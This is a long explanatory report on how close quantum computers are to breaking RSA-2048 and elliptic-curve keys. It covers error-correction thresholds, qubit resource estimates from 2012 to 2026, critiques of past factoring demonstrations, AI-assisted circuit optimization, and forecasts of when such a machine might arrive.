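Error correction uses faulty gates, so it has to remove errors faster than it adds them. Shor then showed how to compute on encoded qubits without decoding them. But on hardware of a given quality, his method worked only for computations up to a certain length.

In 1996, Aharonov and Ben-Or removed this limit in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error*. They encoded each qubit in a block of qubits, then encoded every qubit of that block in the same way, repeating this for several levels. Suppose that a block fails only when two faults coincide, and that encoding leaves the error rate unchanged when it is one in a million. A physical error rate of one in ten million then falls to 10⁻⁸ after the first level, 10⁻¹⁰ after the second and 10⁻¹⁴ after the third. A physical rate of two in a million rises to four in a million after the first level, and rises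 further with each added level.

The break-even rate is called the error-correction threshold. If the error rate is below it, a computation can be arbitrarily long, and the extra qubits and time it needs grow only as a power of the logarithm of its length. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek, and separately Kitaev, also found this result, as Aharonov and Ben-Or acknowledge in their longer paper, *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate*.

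No amount of money could have produced a sound design for a factoring machine in April 1994, because the theory that such a machine depends on did not exist. For its first two years, Shor's algorithm lacked that theory as well as hardware. Later theoretical work has helped bring a working machine closer by raising the error rate it can tolerate. Aharonov and Ben-Or estimated their threshold at about one error in a million operations, while the code that most superconducting designs now use tolerates nearly one in a hundred.

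### How logical errors fall with code distance

That code is the surface code, which grew out of Kitaev's work. It arranges physical qubits in a square grid and needs gates only between neighbours. About half the qubits hold the data, and the rest repeatedly check whether small groups of neighbours agree, as in Shor's three-qubit comparisons. An ordinary computer then uses the pattern of disagreements to work out which errors have probably occurred.

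The size of a patch is its distance, d, the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the stored value without triggering a check. As *Surface code scaling on heavy-hex superconducting quantum processors* (2025) sets out, a patch has d² data qubits and about as many for checking, and it corrects any (d − 1)/2 errors. The logical error rate per round of checks is roughly

A · (p / p*)^((d + 1)/2)

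where p is the physical error rate, p* is the threshold and A is a constant. The number of qubits grows as the square of the distance, while the error rate falls exponentially. The table takes p as a tenth of the threshold and A as 0.01, and allows 2(d + 1)² qubits for each patch and its border.

| Distance | Physical qubits | Errors corrected | Logical error per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 1 | 10⁻⁴ |
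| 7 | 128 | 3 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 15 | 512 | 7 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 25 | 1,352 | 12 | 10⁻¹⁵ |

Here p is a tenth of the threshold, so each increase of two in the distance divides the error by ten. If p were half the threshold, each increase would only halve the error, and reaching 10⁻¹⁵ would take a distance of about 85 and nearly 15,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. A machine whose error rate is only just below the threshold can in principle factor any number, but it would need an impractical number of physical qubits.

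### Where 900,000 qubits go

Craig Gidney of Google Quantum AI applies this to RSA-2048 in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025). He assumes one error per thousand gates, a round of checks every microsecond and a square grid of qubits. One run of his circuit takes about 12 hours and uses fewer than 1,600 logical qubits. Multiplying the qubits by the microseconds in a run gives 6.9 × 10¹³ chances for a logical error. At a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, which he projects at distance 25, a run has a 93 per cent chance of finishing without one.

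Most of the logical qubits hold the exponent and are idle most of the time. Gidney packs them more tightly by using smaller patches and adding checks across groups of patches to catch errors that a single small patch would miss. A stored qubit takes 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352, but it has to move to an ordinary patch before the circuit can work on it.

| Region | Patches or logical qubits | Physical qubits each | Total |
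|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Active qubits | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Compute region | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Whole machine | | | 897,864 |

The machine needs the compute region because the surface code has no direct, protected way to perform a Toffoli gate. The machine has to prepare special states separately, check them, and use up one for each gate. Six small "factories" make these states. Each first prepares simpler states with an error rate of one in ten million, then combines eight of them into one with an error rate below one in a trillion. Together, the six factories produce a finished state every 25 microseconds, which determines how fast the whole computation runs.

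Gidney expects to need about nine runs, which would take just under five days, counting runs lost to errors. He rounds the time up to a week and the machine up to a million qubits because he has not simulated the dense storage under a full workload. A 2019 estimate he co-wrote called for 20 million qubits.

### What has actually been factored

A group at IBM factored 15 in 2001, using seven nuclei in a molecule as qubits. In 2012 a team using photons factored 21 with one qubit and one three-level system. Both experiments ran compiled versions of the algorithm, in which the designers chose a base they knew would make the circuit small.

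To factor 21, the experiment used base 4, whose period is 3. An odd period normally fails, but 4 is the square of 2, so 4 raised to half the period is 2³ = 8, which gives the factors 7 and 3. The short period made the experiment possible, but anyone who already knows the period also knows the factors.

*Pretending to factor large numbers on a quantum computer* (Smolin, Smith and Vargo, 2013) shows that the quantum circuit can be shrunk to two qubits for any product of two different odd primes, if one already knows the primes. Some base always has period 2, and knowing the primes makes it easy to find. For the toy key 33 that base is 10, since 10² = 100 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 33, and the numbers on either side of 10, 9 and 11, share the factors 3 and 11 with 33. With such a base the circuit's output is a random bit, so Smolin and colleagues replaced the circuit with a coin. They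 tossed a penny 20 times to "factor" RSA-768, a 768-bit challenge number, and used another coin for a 20,000-bit number. They concluded that such experiments should be judged by the length of the period found, not by the size of the number.

Other factoring records reached larger numbers because ordinary computing simplified the problem first. To factor 143 in 2012, researchers wrote out the long multiplication of two four-bit numbers and simplified the resulting equations until only four bits were unknown. They then used a quantum device to search for the values that satisfied the equations, but this method is not Shor's algorithm. Dattani and Bryans (2014), in *Quantum factorization of 56153 with only 4 qubits*, pointed out that the same method works for 56,153, whose factors, 233 and 241, differ in only two binary digits.

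*Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer* (Gutmann and Neuhaus, 2025) satirizes such claims. Its main target is a 2024 announcement that a D-Wave machine had factored RSA-2048 numbers. The primes in those numbers were only 2 or 6 apart. When two primes are 2 apart, their product is one less than a perfect square, so adding 1 and taking the square root gives the number midway between them. For example, 35 + 1 = 36, whose square root is 6, so the primes are 5 and 7. For a gap of 6, one adds 9 instead. Gutmann and Neuhaus wrote code to do this on a VIC-20, a 1981 home computer, which would need about 16 seconds per number. They also had a dog bark three times, since 3 is a factor of both 15 and 21.

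Alongside the joke, Gutmann and Neuhaus propose a serious test. An outsider would multiply two random primes of 64 or 128 bits, discard the primes and give the product to the experimenters. The experimenters would have to factor ten such products without first converting them into a different problem on an ordinary computer. A laptop could also factor these numbers, but the test would rule out every trick described above.

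Their criticism of the published records is right, but it doesn't show that quantum computers have barely improved since 2001, because factoring 21 takes far more gates than factoring 15. *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* (Gidney, 2025) counts 21 two-qubit gates in the 2001 circuit for 15, and 2,405 in a circuit for 21 that doesn't rely on knowing the factors in advance. With base 2, the multipliers for 15 are 2, 4, 1, 1, 1 and so on, and multiplying by 1 takes no gates. Multiplying by 4 takes few gates too. In binary 15 is 1111, so doubling a number modulo 15 just moves its bits round by one place. None of the multipliers for 21 is 1, and even the best circuit Gidney knows for multiplying by 4 modulo 21 takes 41 Toffoli gates.

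A circuit with a hundred times as many gates needs errors a hundred times rarer. Error correction is the likely way to achieve that, but it could multiply the number of qubits by a hundred. The record for the largest number factored could therefore stay at 15 for decades, even as gates, qubit numbers and error-correcting codes all improve. Gidney does not count the 2012 result towards that record. He recommends watching whether logical qubits become more reliable as they get larger.

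### The hardware in late 2026

Three kinds of machine lead on that measure. Superconducting processors use circuits on a chip, cooled almost to absolute zero. Trapped-ion machines hold charged atoms in electric fields, and neutral-atom machines hold uncharged ones in focused laser beams. The table uses Google's 2025 *Nature* paper on its Willow chip, figures the company Quantinuum published for its Helios machine in November 2025, and neutral-atom experiments from 2023 to 2025.

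| | Superconducting (Willow) | Trapped ion (Helios) | Neutral atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits operated together | 105 | 98 | up to about 500 |
| Two-qubit gate error | about 0.3% | about 0.08% | about 0.5% |
| Logical qubits shown | 1, at distance 7 | 48, in a small code | 48, in codes that mainly detect errors |
| Evidence on error correction | error halves as distance grows by 2 | encoded qubits beat bare ones | about twofold below threshold |

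Counts of logical qubits are not comparable across machines, because a small code can make one logical qubit from two physical qubits but removes few errors, while Google used 101 physical qubits to store one logical qubit. That logical qubit had an error rate of 0.143 per cent per round, and each increase of two in the code distance divided the rate by 2.14. If that ratio held at every size, reaching an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would take a distance of about 81 and some 13,400 physical qubits per logical qubit, ten times what Gidney allows. Better gates would raise the ratio, so halving physical errors may help a laboratory more than doubling its qubits.

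Other groups have since seen logical errors fall as the code grows. In October 2026, Kan, Hoyt, Garner and colleagues reported this in *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory*, using an IBM processor that outside users can access over the internet. But they chose which patches of the chip to run the code on, and a factoring machine would need nearly every patch to be as good as those.

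Storing a logical qubit is also easier than computing with it. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) describes operations between patches on a 107-qubit chip, with error correction running throughout and without discarding bad runs. Every patch had distance three, the smallest distance that can correct an error. Two other groups reported related steps in *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (2026) and *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026).

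Neutral atoms have the largest reported qubit counts. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an array of 6,100 trapped atoms, but nobody has computed with that array. Accurate two-qubit gates need intense laser light, and experimenters have so far achieved such gates only across regions of a few hundred atoms. The machines are also slow. A round of error checks has taken several milliseconds, compared with about a microsecond on a superconducting chip. But the atoms can move, so a code can link qubits that start far apart, and laboratories have learned to replace lost atoms during operation. Cain and colleagues, most of whom work at the neutral-atom company Oratomic, expect more laser power and better use of it to extend accurate gates to thousands of atoms.

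Trapped ions have the most accurate gates in the table, and Helios can connect any pair of its qubits, but trapped-ion gates are much slower than superconducting ones. Every platform falls far short of Gidney's machine in both the number of qubits and the reliability of each logical qubit.

### The remaining doubts

Some scientists still think no quantum computer will ever reach a useful size. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Case Against Quantum Computing*, argues that no experimenter could control the roughly 10³⁰⁰ continuously varying amplitudes in the state of a thousand qubits. Haroche and Raimond had used the same number in 1996. But describing a thousand tossed coins takes just as many probabilities, and nobody has to set those one by one. The operator of a quantum computer controls the gates, and error correction checks small groups of qubits, so the work grows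 with the number of qubits, not the number of amplitudes. Aaronson, in *Happy New Year! My response to M. I. Dyakonov*, agrees that the feasibility of large machines was an open question, but not that this justifies Dyakonov's pessimism.

Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, accepts the threshold theorem but doubts that its conditions hold in nature. He expects errors in highly entangled qubits to occur together, and argues that small noisy devices lack the computational power to create the good error-correcting codes that larger ones would need.

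The below-threshold experiments count against the second part of this. They also count against Haroche and Raimond's claim that decoherence must become unmanageable as systems grow, since Google's logical qubit lasted longer when it was spread over more physical qubits. Correlated errors are a more serious worry. Aharonov and Ben-Or's proof allows some correlation, as long as the chance of k particular faults happening together still falls as the k-th power of a small number. A burst of errors that hits a whole patch of qubits at once breaks this condition.

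Google's team looked for such bursts using a simpler code that guards against only one kind of error. The team found about one an hour, or one in every three billion rounds. At that rate, a single patch of that size would have about a dozen bursts during a 12-hour factoring run, and Gidney's machine would have well over a thousand patches.

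## How fast is the gap between requirement and machine closing?

A standard 2012 estimate was that breaking RSA-2048 would take about a billion physical qubits. A 2025 estimate for the same kind of hardware is fewer than a million. Both are resource estimates, which are calculations of the qubits and time an algorithm would need on a machine with stated properties, so they can fall without anyone building anything. Processors have grown far more slowly than the estimates have shrunk, so the gap has narrowed mostly because the estimates fell.

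### Estimates for RSA-2048 since 2012

Austin Fowler and colleagues gave the billion-qubit figure in a 2012 paper on the surface code. Gidney and Ekerå lowered it to 20 million in 2019, and Gidney lowered it to just under 900,000 in 2025. All of them assumed superconducting qubits in a square grid, with each qubit interacting only with its four neighbours and about one gate in a thousand failing.

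The 2026 designs assume other kinds of machine. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026), by Webster, Berent and colleagues at the Sydney company Iceberg Quantum, keeps the same speed and error rate but lets distant qubits interact. Cain and colleagues use neutral atoms. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, mostly by staff of the French company Alice & Bob, relies on a superconducting circuit whose bit value almost never flips.

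| Estimate | Physical qubits | Runtime | Hardware assumed | Error rate assumed | Million qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | about 1 billion | about 1 day | superconducting grid | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | superconducting grid | 0.1% | 6.7 |
| Gidney, 2025 | 900,000 | 5 days | superconducting grid | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | under 100,000 | about 1 month | fast qubits with long-range links | 0.1% | about 3 |
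| Cain and colleagues, March 2026, smallest | 11,033 | about 106 years | neutral atoms | just under 0.1% | about 430 |
| The same, medium | 13,255 | about 27 years | neutral atoms | just under 0.1% | about 130 |
| The same, fastest | 102,000 | 97 days | neutral atoms | about 0.1% | 9.9 |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | cat qubits | 0.05% phase errors, no bit-flips | 0.07 |

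The last column multiplies the number of qubits by the days they have to run. It shows whether a design reduces the total work or only uses fewer qubits for longer.

### How the circuit shrank

Until 2024, the smallest known circuits for factoring an n-bit number used about 1.5n logical qubits. Most researchers assumed nobody could go below n, because arithmetic modulo an n-bit number seemed to require an n-bit register. Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher then found a way to do without that register.

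Their method, approximate residue arithmetic, represents a large number by its remainders when divided by many small primes. With the primes 3, 5 and 7, the number 52 becomes (1, 2, 3). Doubling each remainder gives (2, 4, 6), which are the remainders of 104. To recover 104, one multiplies these remainders by 70, 21 and 15 and adds the results to get 314, which leaves a remainder of 104 when divided by 3 × 5 × 7 = 105.

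For RSA-2048, the circuit uses roughly 20,000 primes of about 21 bits each. It processes one prime at a time in a small register, adds that prime's contribution to a running total, then clears the register for the next. Small errors only add up in this final sum, whereas each step in a chain of multiplications would magnify earlier errors, so the circuit can keep the leading 33 bits of the total and drop about 2,000 others. Exponents one period apart then give only nearly equal totals, but with some extra care the interference still reveals the period.

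The first version was very slow because it needed two trillion Toffoli gates, compared with three billion in the 2019 design. Gidney reduced this to 6.5 billion, partly by having the circuit look up precomputed results for several exponent bits at once. He also merged the step that clears one prime's intermediate sum with the step that computes the next one.

The Ekerå-Håstad variant also saves qubits by using a shorter exponent in each run. Each run yields only part of the answer, and an ordinary computer combines the parts. Gidney's exponent has 1,280 qubits instead of the textbook 4,096, but his method needs about nine runs. A shorter exponent also means fewer multiplications and fewer primes. Altogether, his circuit needs 1,399 logical qubits, while the 2019 circuit needed a little over 6,000.

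### How error correction got cheaper

Gidney packs idle logical qubits about three times more tightly and also saves space on magic states, the special states that Toffoli gates use up. The 2019 design made them by distillation, which combines many poor states into a few good ones, in factories that each covered 120 surface-code patches. A newer technique called cultivation grows a state inside a single small patch, checks it repeatedly and discards it if a check fails. With cultivation as the first stage, a factory covers 12 patches.

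The designs by Webster and colleagues and by Cain and colleagues benefit most from high-rate codes, which store many logical qubits in one block of physical qubits. The largest block in the atom design stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 data qubits, with a distance of at most 24. Storing the same number of logical qubits in surface-code patches of distance 24 would take about 850,000 data qubits.

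A high-rate code uses the same physical qubits to protect many logical ones, so it needs fewer physical qubits to store each logical qubit. But it compares qubits that may lie far apart, which makes the wiring more complicated than the surface code's flat chip with short wires. Computation is also more complicated, because the machine has to act on one logical qubit without disturbing the others in its block.

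### What Regev's algorithm added

In August 2023 the computer scientist Oded Regev published a different quantum factoring algorithm. With fast multiplication, each run on an n-bit number takes roughly n^1.5 gates, compared with roughly n² for Shor's algorithm.

To factor an n-bit number, Shor's algorithm takes on the order of n multiplications of n-bit numbers. Regev's algorithm raises about √n small numbers to much smaller powers than Shor's does and multiplies the results. Because the starting numbers are small, many of the products stay short, and only about √n multiplications involve full-length numbers. For RSA-2048, √n is about 45. Each run gives only partial information, so an ordinary computer combines the readings from roughly √n runs.

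The total number of gates over all runs therefore grows about as fast as before. But each run is shorter, so it can tolerate a higher error rate, and several machines can share the runs.

Memory was the main drawback. Regev's circuit repeatedly squares a number modulo N, and a reversible circuit cannot simply overwrite a number with its square, because different numbers can have the same square. Modulo 21, for example, 2, 5, 16 and 19 all square to 4. The first version therefore had to keep intermediate results, and its memory grew as n^1.5, or about 93,000 qubits for RSA-2048 before any constant factor. Seyoon Ragavan and Vinod Vaikuntanathan later cut the memory and showed how to discard corrupted runs. But *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* describes the best versions of Regev's algorithm as less practical than current versions of Shor's, and none of the estimates in the table uses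 it.

### Gains on the same hardware and gains from new assumptions

Between 2012 and 2025, the number of qubits required fell about a thousandfold on nearly unchanged assumptions, halving every 16 months or so. Qubit-days fell less evenly. They dropped about 150-fold by 2019, but only by a third from 2019 to 2025, because Gidney's 2025 machine is 22 times smaller than the 2019 one but runs 15 times longer. Most of the 2025 reduction in qubits therefore came from accepting a longer running time. An attacker who can wait a week would accept that trade, since building the machine is the hard part.

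Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits tenfold again without changing the physical assumptions. Nine months later, Webster and colleagues made such a cut by changing one of those assumptions. Their qubits need links that a flat grid does not have, but their error rate and speed, which they describe as standard, match Gidney's.

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), a group of Google researchers and outside co-authors, criticise this choice in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They point out that the design connects each qubit to ten others in a layout that cannot lie flat, and that its codes lack extensive simulations and efficient decoders, the programs that use the checks to work out which errors have occurred. In their view, a flat machine with more qubits may be easier to build than a smaller one with these connections.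 Google builds flat chips and has an interest in that conclusion, but nobody has yet shown a superconducting processor with the connections the design needs.

Neutral atoms can form such links, but they are slow, which raises the number of qubits needed. Webster and colleagues calculate that if a round of error checks takes a millisecond instead of a microsecond, finishing in a month requires 9.5 million qubits at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, or 2.7 million at 0.01 per cent. The figure of 100,000 qubits therefore applies only to a machine with the speed of superconducting circuits and connections closer to those of atoms.

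### How long the smallest atom designs would run

Cain and colleagues claim in their paper's title that Shor's algorithm can run with as few as 10,000 atomic qubits. For RSA-2048, their design with 13,255 qubits needs about 133 rounds of checks for each Toffoli gate. At a millisecond per round, running 6.5 billion gates one after another would take about 27 years. The design with 11,033 qubits has a smaller processing area, so it moves data in and out more often and would take about 106 years.

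Nine machines could share the roughly nine runs. Each would have to protect its quantum state for about three years without a logical error, or for more than eleven years in the smallest design. Together they would contain at least as many atoms as the 102,000-qubit version.

That larger version finishes in 97 days because it performs up to 1,160 Toffoli gates at once. The paper calls the estimate preliminary. It assumes that the machine can operate on many logical qubits in the same block in parallel, but simulations have tested the error rates of this technique on only about ten operations at a time. The estimate also assumes that each round takes one millisecond. At five milliseconds, which is closer to present experiments, the computation would take about 16 months.

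Ten thousand qubits is a more realistic figure for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve. The smallest design for that problem has 9,739 qubits and would take about two and a half years, by the paper's cycle counts. A design with 11,961 qubits would take 264 days, and a parallel one with about 26,000 would take ten days.

### What the cat-qubit figure assumes

A cat qubit stores its two values as oscillations of an electromagnetic field with opposite phases. Adding photons to the field makes bit-flips exponentially rarer, while phase errors increase only in proportion to the number of photons. The error-correcting code then needs to correct only phase errors, which takes far fewer qubits than correcting both kinds.

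The estimate of 22,593 qubits includes no protection against bit-flips. A single run uses all of them for 7.84 hours, about 20 years of qubit time in total, so each qubit has to hold its bit value for about a century on average. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* acknowledges that even the two months needed for a much smaller test problem is far beyond anything yet measured. If bit-flips came once an hour, another layer of correction would raise the total to about 45,000 qubits.

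The phase-error assumption matters less, since doubling the rate to 0.1 per cent raises the figures only to 25,673 qubits and 3.63 days. Even the 45,000-qubit version would be far smaller than Gidney's machine. Cat qubits could therefore shorten the wait considerably if laboratories can make thousands of them with long bit-flip times and connect them without reducing those times.

Most of these estimates also ignore defective qubits. Gidney, for instance, assumes a complete grid with the same error rate everywhere. If one qubit in a thousand on a real chip were defective, each of his ordinary patches would contain one or two defective qubits on average. The code can work around them, but the patch then corrects fewer errors, so it has to be larger. Neutral atoms have an advantage because they are identical and the machine can replace those it loses.

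### Elliptic-curve keys need a smaller machine

A 256-bit elliptic-curve key is harder to break than RSA-2048 on an ordinary computer but easier on a quantum computer, because the computing resources Shor's algorithm needs depend mainly on the length of the numbers involved.

Babbush and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that breaking secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin uses, takes either at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates or at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Gidney's estimate for RSA-2048 has a similar number of logical qubits but 70 to 90 times as many gates.

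On a superconducting grid with the usual 0.1 per cent error rate, either version would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. The control electronics need about 10 microseconds to react to a measurement, and allowing about 15 microseconds for each Toffoli gate gives a runtime of 18 or 23 minutes. Half of the computation depends only on the curve, so the machine could do that half in advance and need only 9 or 12 minutes after receiving the public key.

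The paper describes the number of physical qubits as nearly 20 times lower than in earlier work, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the earlier one, nine million, was for a photonic machine, which computes with light. The logical circuits are easier to compare, and by the paper's own calculation, their number of qubits multiplied by their number of gates fell roughly tenfold.

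Google withheld the circuits but published a cryptographic proof that they exist at the stated size. In June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) provided independent confirmation with open circuits of about the same size and slightly fewer Toffoli gates. The lowest gate count previously published for a single key was about 200 million.

### AI agents and the cost of a point addition

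Almost all the work in the elliptic-curve attack consists of adding points on the curve. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender et al., 2026) describes a 2026 contest in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents competed to reduce the computing resources needed for one such addition. A program tested each submitted circuit on random inputs and scored it by multiplying its number of qubits by its average number of Toffoli gates. Anyone could then build on the accepted circuits. The agents were ordinary commercial ones, and people chose directions and judged ideas.

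By 26 July the best score had fallen 86 per cent, from 10.75 billion to 1.50 billion. That drop overstates the advance, because the starting circuit was much worse than Google's, which scores about 3 billion. The contest also made the task easier by supplying one of the two points as ordinary data, while a real attack has to select it in superposition. A version adapted to the real task uses 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates. Adjusted for its occasional failures, it scores 1.96 billion, about a third below Google's circuit, although the two counts follow somewhat different conventions.

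The agents therefore helped improve on a very recent result, in a setting where a program could check every proposal. The contest had no comparison group working without AI, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the agents. The improvement also does not apply to breaking RSA-2048, which needs different arithmetic.

A design for a complete attack already uses one of the contest's circuits. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a design by Häner and colleagues with 1,457 logical qubits and 39.3 million Toffoli gates per run. It splits the computation into 102 shorter runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million gates. The number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates is 3.87 times smaller for each run, so the machine can tolerate a logical error rate nearly four times higher, but the full attack takes almost nine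 times as much work.

They also prove that splitting alone can shrink the largest run by a factor of at most 1.86 if the total work may rise no more than tenfold, because a run that handles too few exponent values yields almost no information about the key. The rest of their gain comes from more efficient arithmetic, including the contest circuit.

### Need and supply

A rough comparison using Google's processors, which are one kind of quantum hardware, shows the gap narrowing 44-fold since 2019. That year, the Sycamore chip had 53 working qubits, and the best estimate of the number needed to break RSA-2048 was 20 million, about 380,000 times as many. Willow has 105, and Gidney's estimate is about 900,000, about 8,600 times as many. The lower estimate accounts for a factor of 22 and the larger chip for a factor of two. Counting qubits understates the progress in hardware because Willow's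 are also accurate enough for error correction to work, but building large numbers of them has barely begun.

The gap looks smaller for neutral atoms. The 97-day design needs about 200 times as many qubits as the roughly 500 that experimenters have used together in a computation. Laboratories have trapped 6,100 atoms in an array. According to Cain and colleagues, they have also made arrays of 360,000 optical traps but have not yet filled them.

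Theory cannot keep closing the gap at the same rate. A machine needs more physical qubits than logical ones, and the current circuits for RSA-2048 use about 1,400 logical qubits. The smallest atom design uses only eight times that many physical qubits, and Cain and colleagues expect better codes to save at most another factor of two unless the algorithm shrinks or the gates improve. There is more room to cut runtimes, and to cut qubit counts on the superconducting grid, where each logical qubit still takes hundreds of physical ones. Babbush and colleagues also suspect that elliptic-curve circuits can be improved more than RSA circuits, because fewer people have worked on them.

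Extrapolating from chip size gives very different dates depending on the assumed growth rate. Going from 105 qubits to 900,000 takes about 13 doublings. If the number of qubits doubled every year from now on, a large enough grid would arrive around 2039. At the pace from Sycamore to Willow, one doubling in about five years, it would take until the 2090s. Companies hope to develop a module that works well and then connect many copies, rather than grow at either steady rate.

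### Forecasts of arrival

Some researchers derive dates from explicit assumptions about hardware. Long and colleagues report that Pierre-Luc Dallaire-Demers and colleagues estimate a 256-bit elliptic-curve key will be broken between 2027 and 2033. For that to happen in 2027, machines would have to grow from hundreds of physical qubits to at least ten thousand within about a year, and run reliably for months at that size. Evidence from late 2026 makes this look very unlikely.

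Company roadmaps are statements of intent, and companies write them partly for customers and investors. In its June 2025 roadmap, IBM plans a machine with 200 logical qubits and 100 million gates in 2029, and one with 2,000 logical qubits and a billion gates in 2033. The 2029 machine would have too few logical qubits for either attack. If IBM is counting T gates, of which a Toffoli gate uses four to seven, the 2033 machine could run Google's elliptic-curve circuit but would fall short of one RSA-2048 run by a factor of about three or more. IonQ, which builds trapped-ion machines, has announced a target of two million physical qubits for 2030, up from about a hundred.

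The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that advises the financial sector, surveys specialists every year. In its 2024 survey, 32 specialists gave an average chance of 19 to 34 per cent that by 2034 a quantum computer would be able to break RSA-2048 within a day. The average is a range because the specialists chose bands of probability instead of exact figures. They answered before Gidney's 2025 estimate and the 2026 designs, so the survey does not reflect the recent fall in requirements.

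Dyakonov and Kalai do not expect a useful machine ever to be built. Gidney, who has done as much as anyone to lower the requirement, falls between them and the roadmaps. He supports phasing out vulnerable encryption from 2030, but wrote in 2025 that he did not expect a large enough machine by then.

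## If a large enough machine is built, will its effect be sudden?

Suppose a quantum computer breaks an RSA-2048 key in 2035. The record for the largest number factored would jump decades ahead of its past trend, although engineers who track qubit counts and error rates would have seen the hardware improve for years. Who owns the first machine and how fast it runs would also affect how sudden the practical effect is.

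### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. It counts 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything longer as large. It also calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it, which it judges case by case.

They applied this method to 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans and ship sizes to chess programs. Twelve of the trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large and robust jump, and 16 had a robust jump of some size. But the researchers chose trends that looked likely to jump, so these shares are at best upper limits for technology in general. The 21 areas did not include cryptanalysis or quantum computing.

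The causes of past jumps are more useful here than their frequency. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) traces some of these jumps to a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Planes then became faster every few years without affecting the transatlantic record, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. The first plane to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner.

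The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, followed the same pattern. A missile that coasts most of the way across the Atlantic has to travel at about 7,000 knots, so the first rocket with enough range was bound to be far faster than any plane. Grace points out that anyone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump.

Quantum factoring has a threshold too. Quantum computers can gain more qubits, and more accurate ones, for decades without affecting the factoring record, because ordinary computers can already factor any number that a small quantum computer could.

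### The factoring record since 1999

AI Impacts did not study factoring, but its method is easy to apply here. The table lists the main records for factoring RSA-type numbers. Loria's *Integer Factoring Records*, a list on the website of a laboratory in Nancy, gives the dates from 2005 to 2020. The last column estimates the work for each number relative to the first, using the running-time formula for the number field sieve.

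| Date | Number | Bits | Estimated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1999 | RSA-155 | 512 | 1 |
| December 2003 | RSA-576 | 576 | 11 |
| May 2005 | RSA-200 | 663 | 220 |
| December 2009 | RSA-768 | 768 | 6,100 |
| December 2019 | RSA-240 | 795 | 14,000 |
| February 2020 | RSA-250 | 829 | 37,000 |
| September 2026 | RSA-260 | 862 | 97,000 |
| September 2026 | RSA-896 | 896 | 250,000 |

From 1999 to 2020 the factoring record rose by 317 bits, or about 15 bits a year. At that rate it would reach 2,048 bits around 2100, so a quantum computer that factored a 2,048-bit number in 2035 would do so about 65 years early. AI Impacts would call this a moderate jump, so it would not be among the 32 per cent.

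The result depends on which period is used to measure the trend. From December 2009 to February 2020, the record grew by only about six bits a year. If that slower rate continued, the record would not reach 2,048 bits until about 2220, and a break in 2035 would be a large jump of nearly 190 years.

Both calculations assume that every extra bit is equally hard, but the work rises much faster than the key length. By the sieve formula, RSA-2048 is roughly 2 × 10¹¹ times harder to factor than RSA-250, the 829-bit record. The formula is approximate but agrees well with published figures. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that RSA-250 took 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). Scaling this up gives about 540,000 core-years for a 1,024-bit key, and Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) estimates 500,000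 to a million. The same scaling gives about 600 trillion core-years for RSA-2048.

However, the work behind each record has also grown quickly. It increased about 37,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, doubling every 16 months. RSA-2048 lies about 38 doublings beyond the 829-bit record, so at that pace ordinary computers would reach it around 2071, and a quantum break in 2035 would be only about 35 years early. All three estimates far exceed AI Impacts' ten-year minimum, so the break would count as a jump in this record, but the size of the jump is uncertain by a factor of five.

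The two records of September 2026 hardly change this. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 with the existing sieve method. He moved the heavy computation to graphics chips and used AI agents to help write and tune the code. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that this made sieving, the main step, about ten times cheaper than it is with the best publicly known method. Sixteen days later, Steve Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with help from the AI model Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker.

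At this size, a tenfold saving adds about 80 bits to the size of number that can be factored, while RSA-2048 is still more than 1,150 bits away. The new records also did not get ahead of the old trend. The 2020 record had stood for more than six years, and at the old rate of 15 bits a year, the record should have reached about 930 bits by September 2026.

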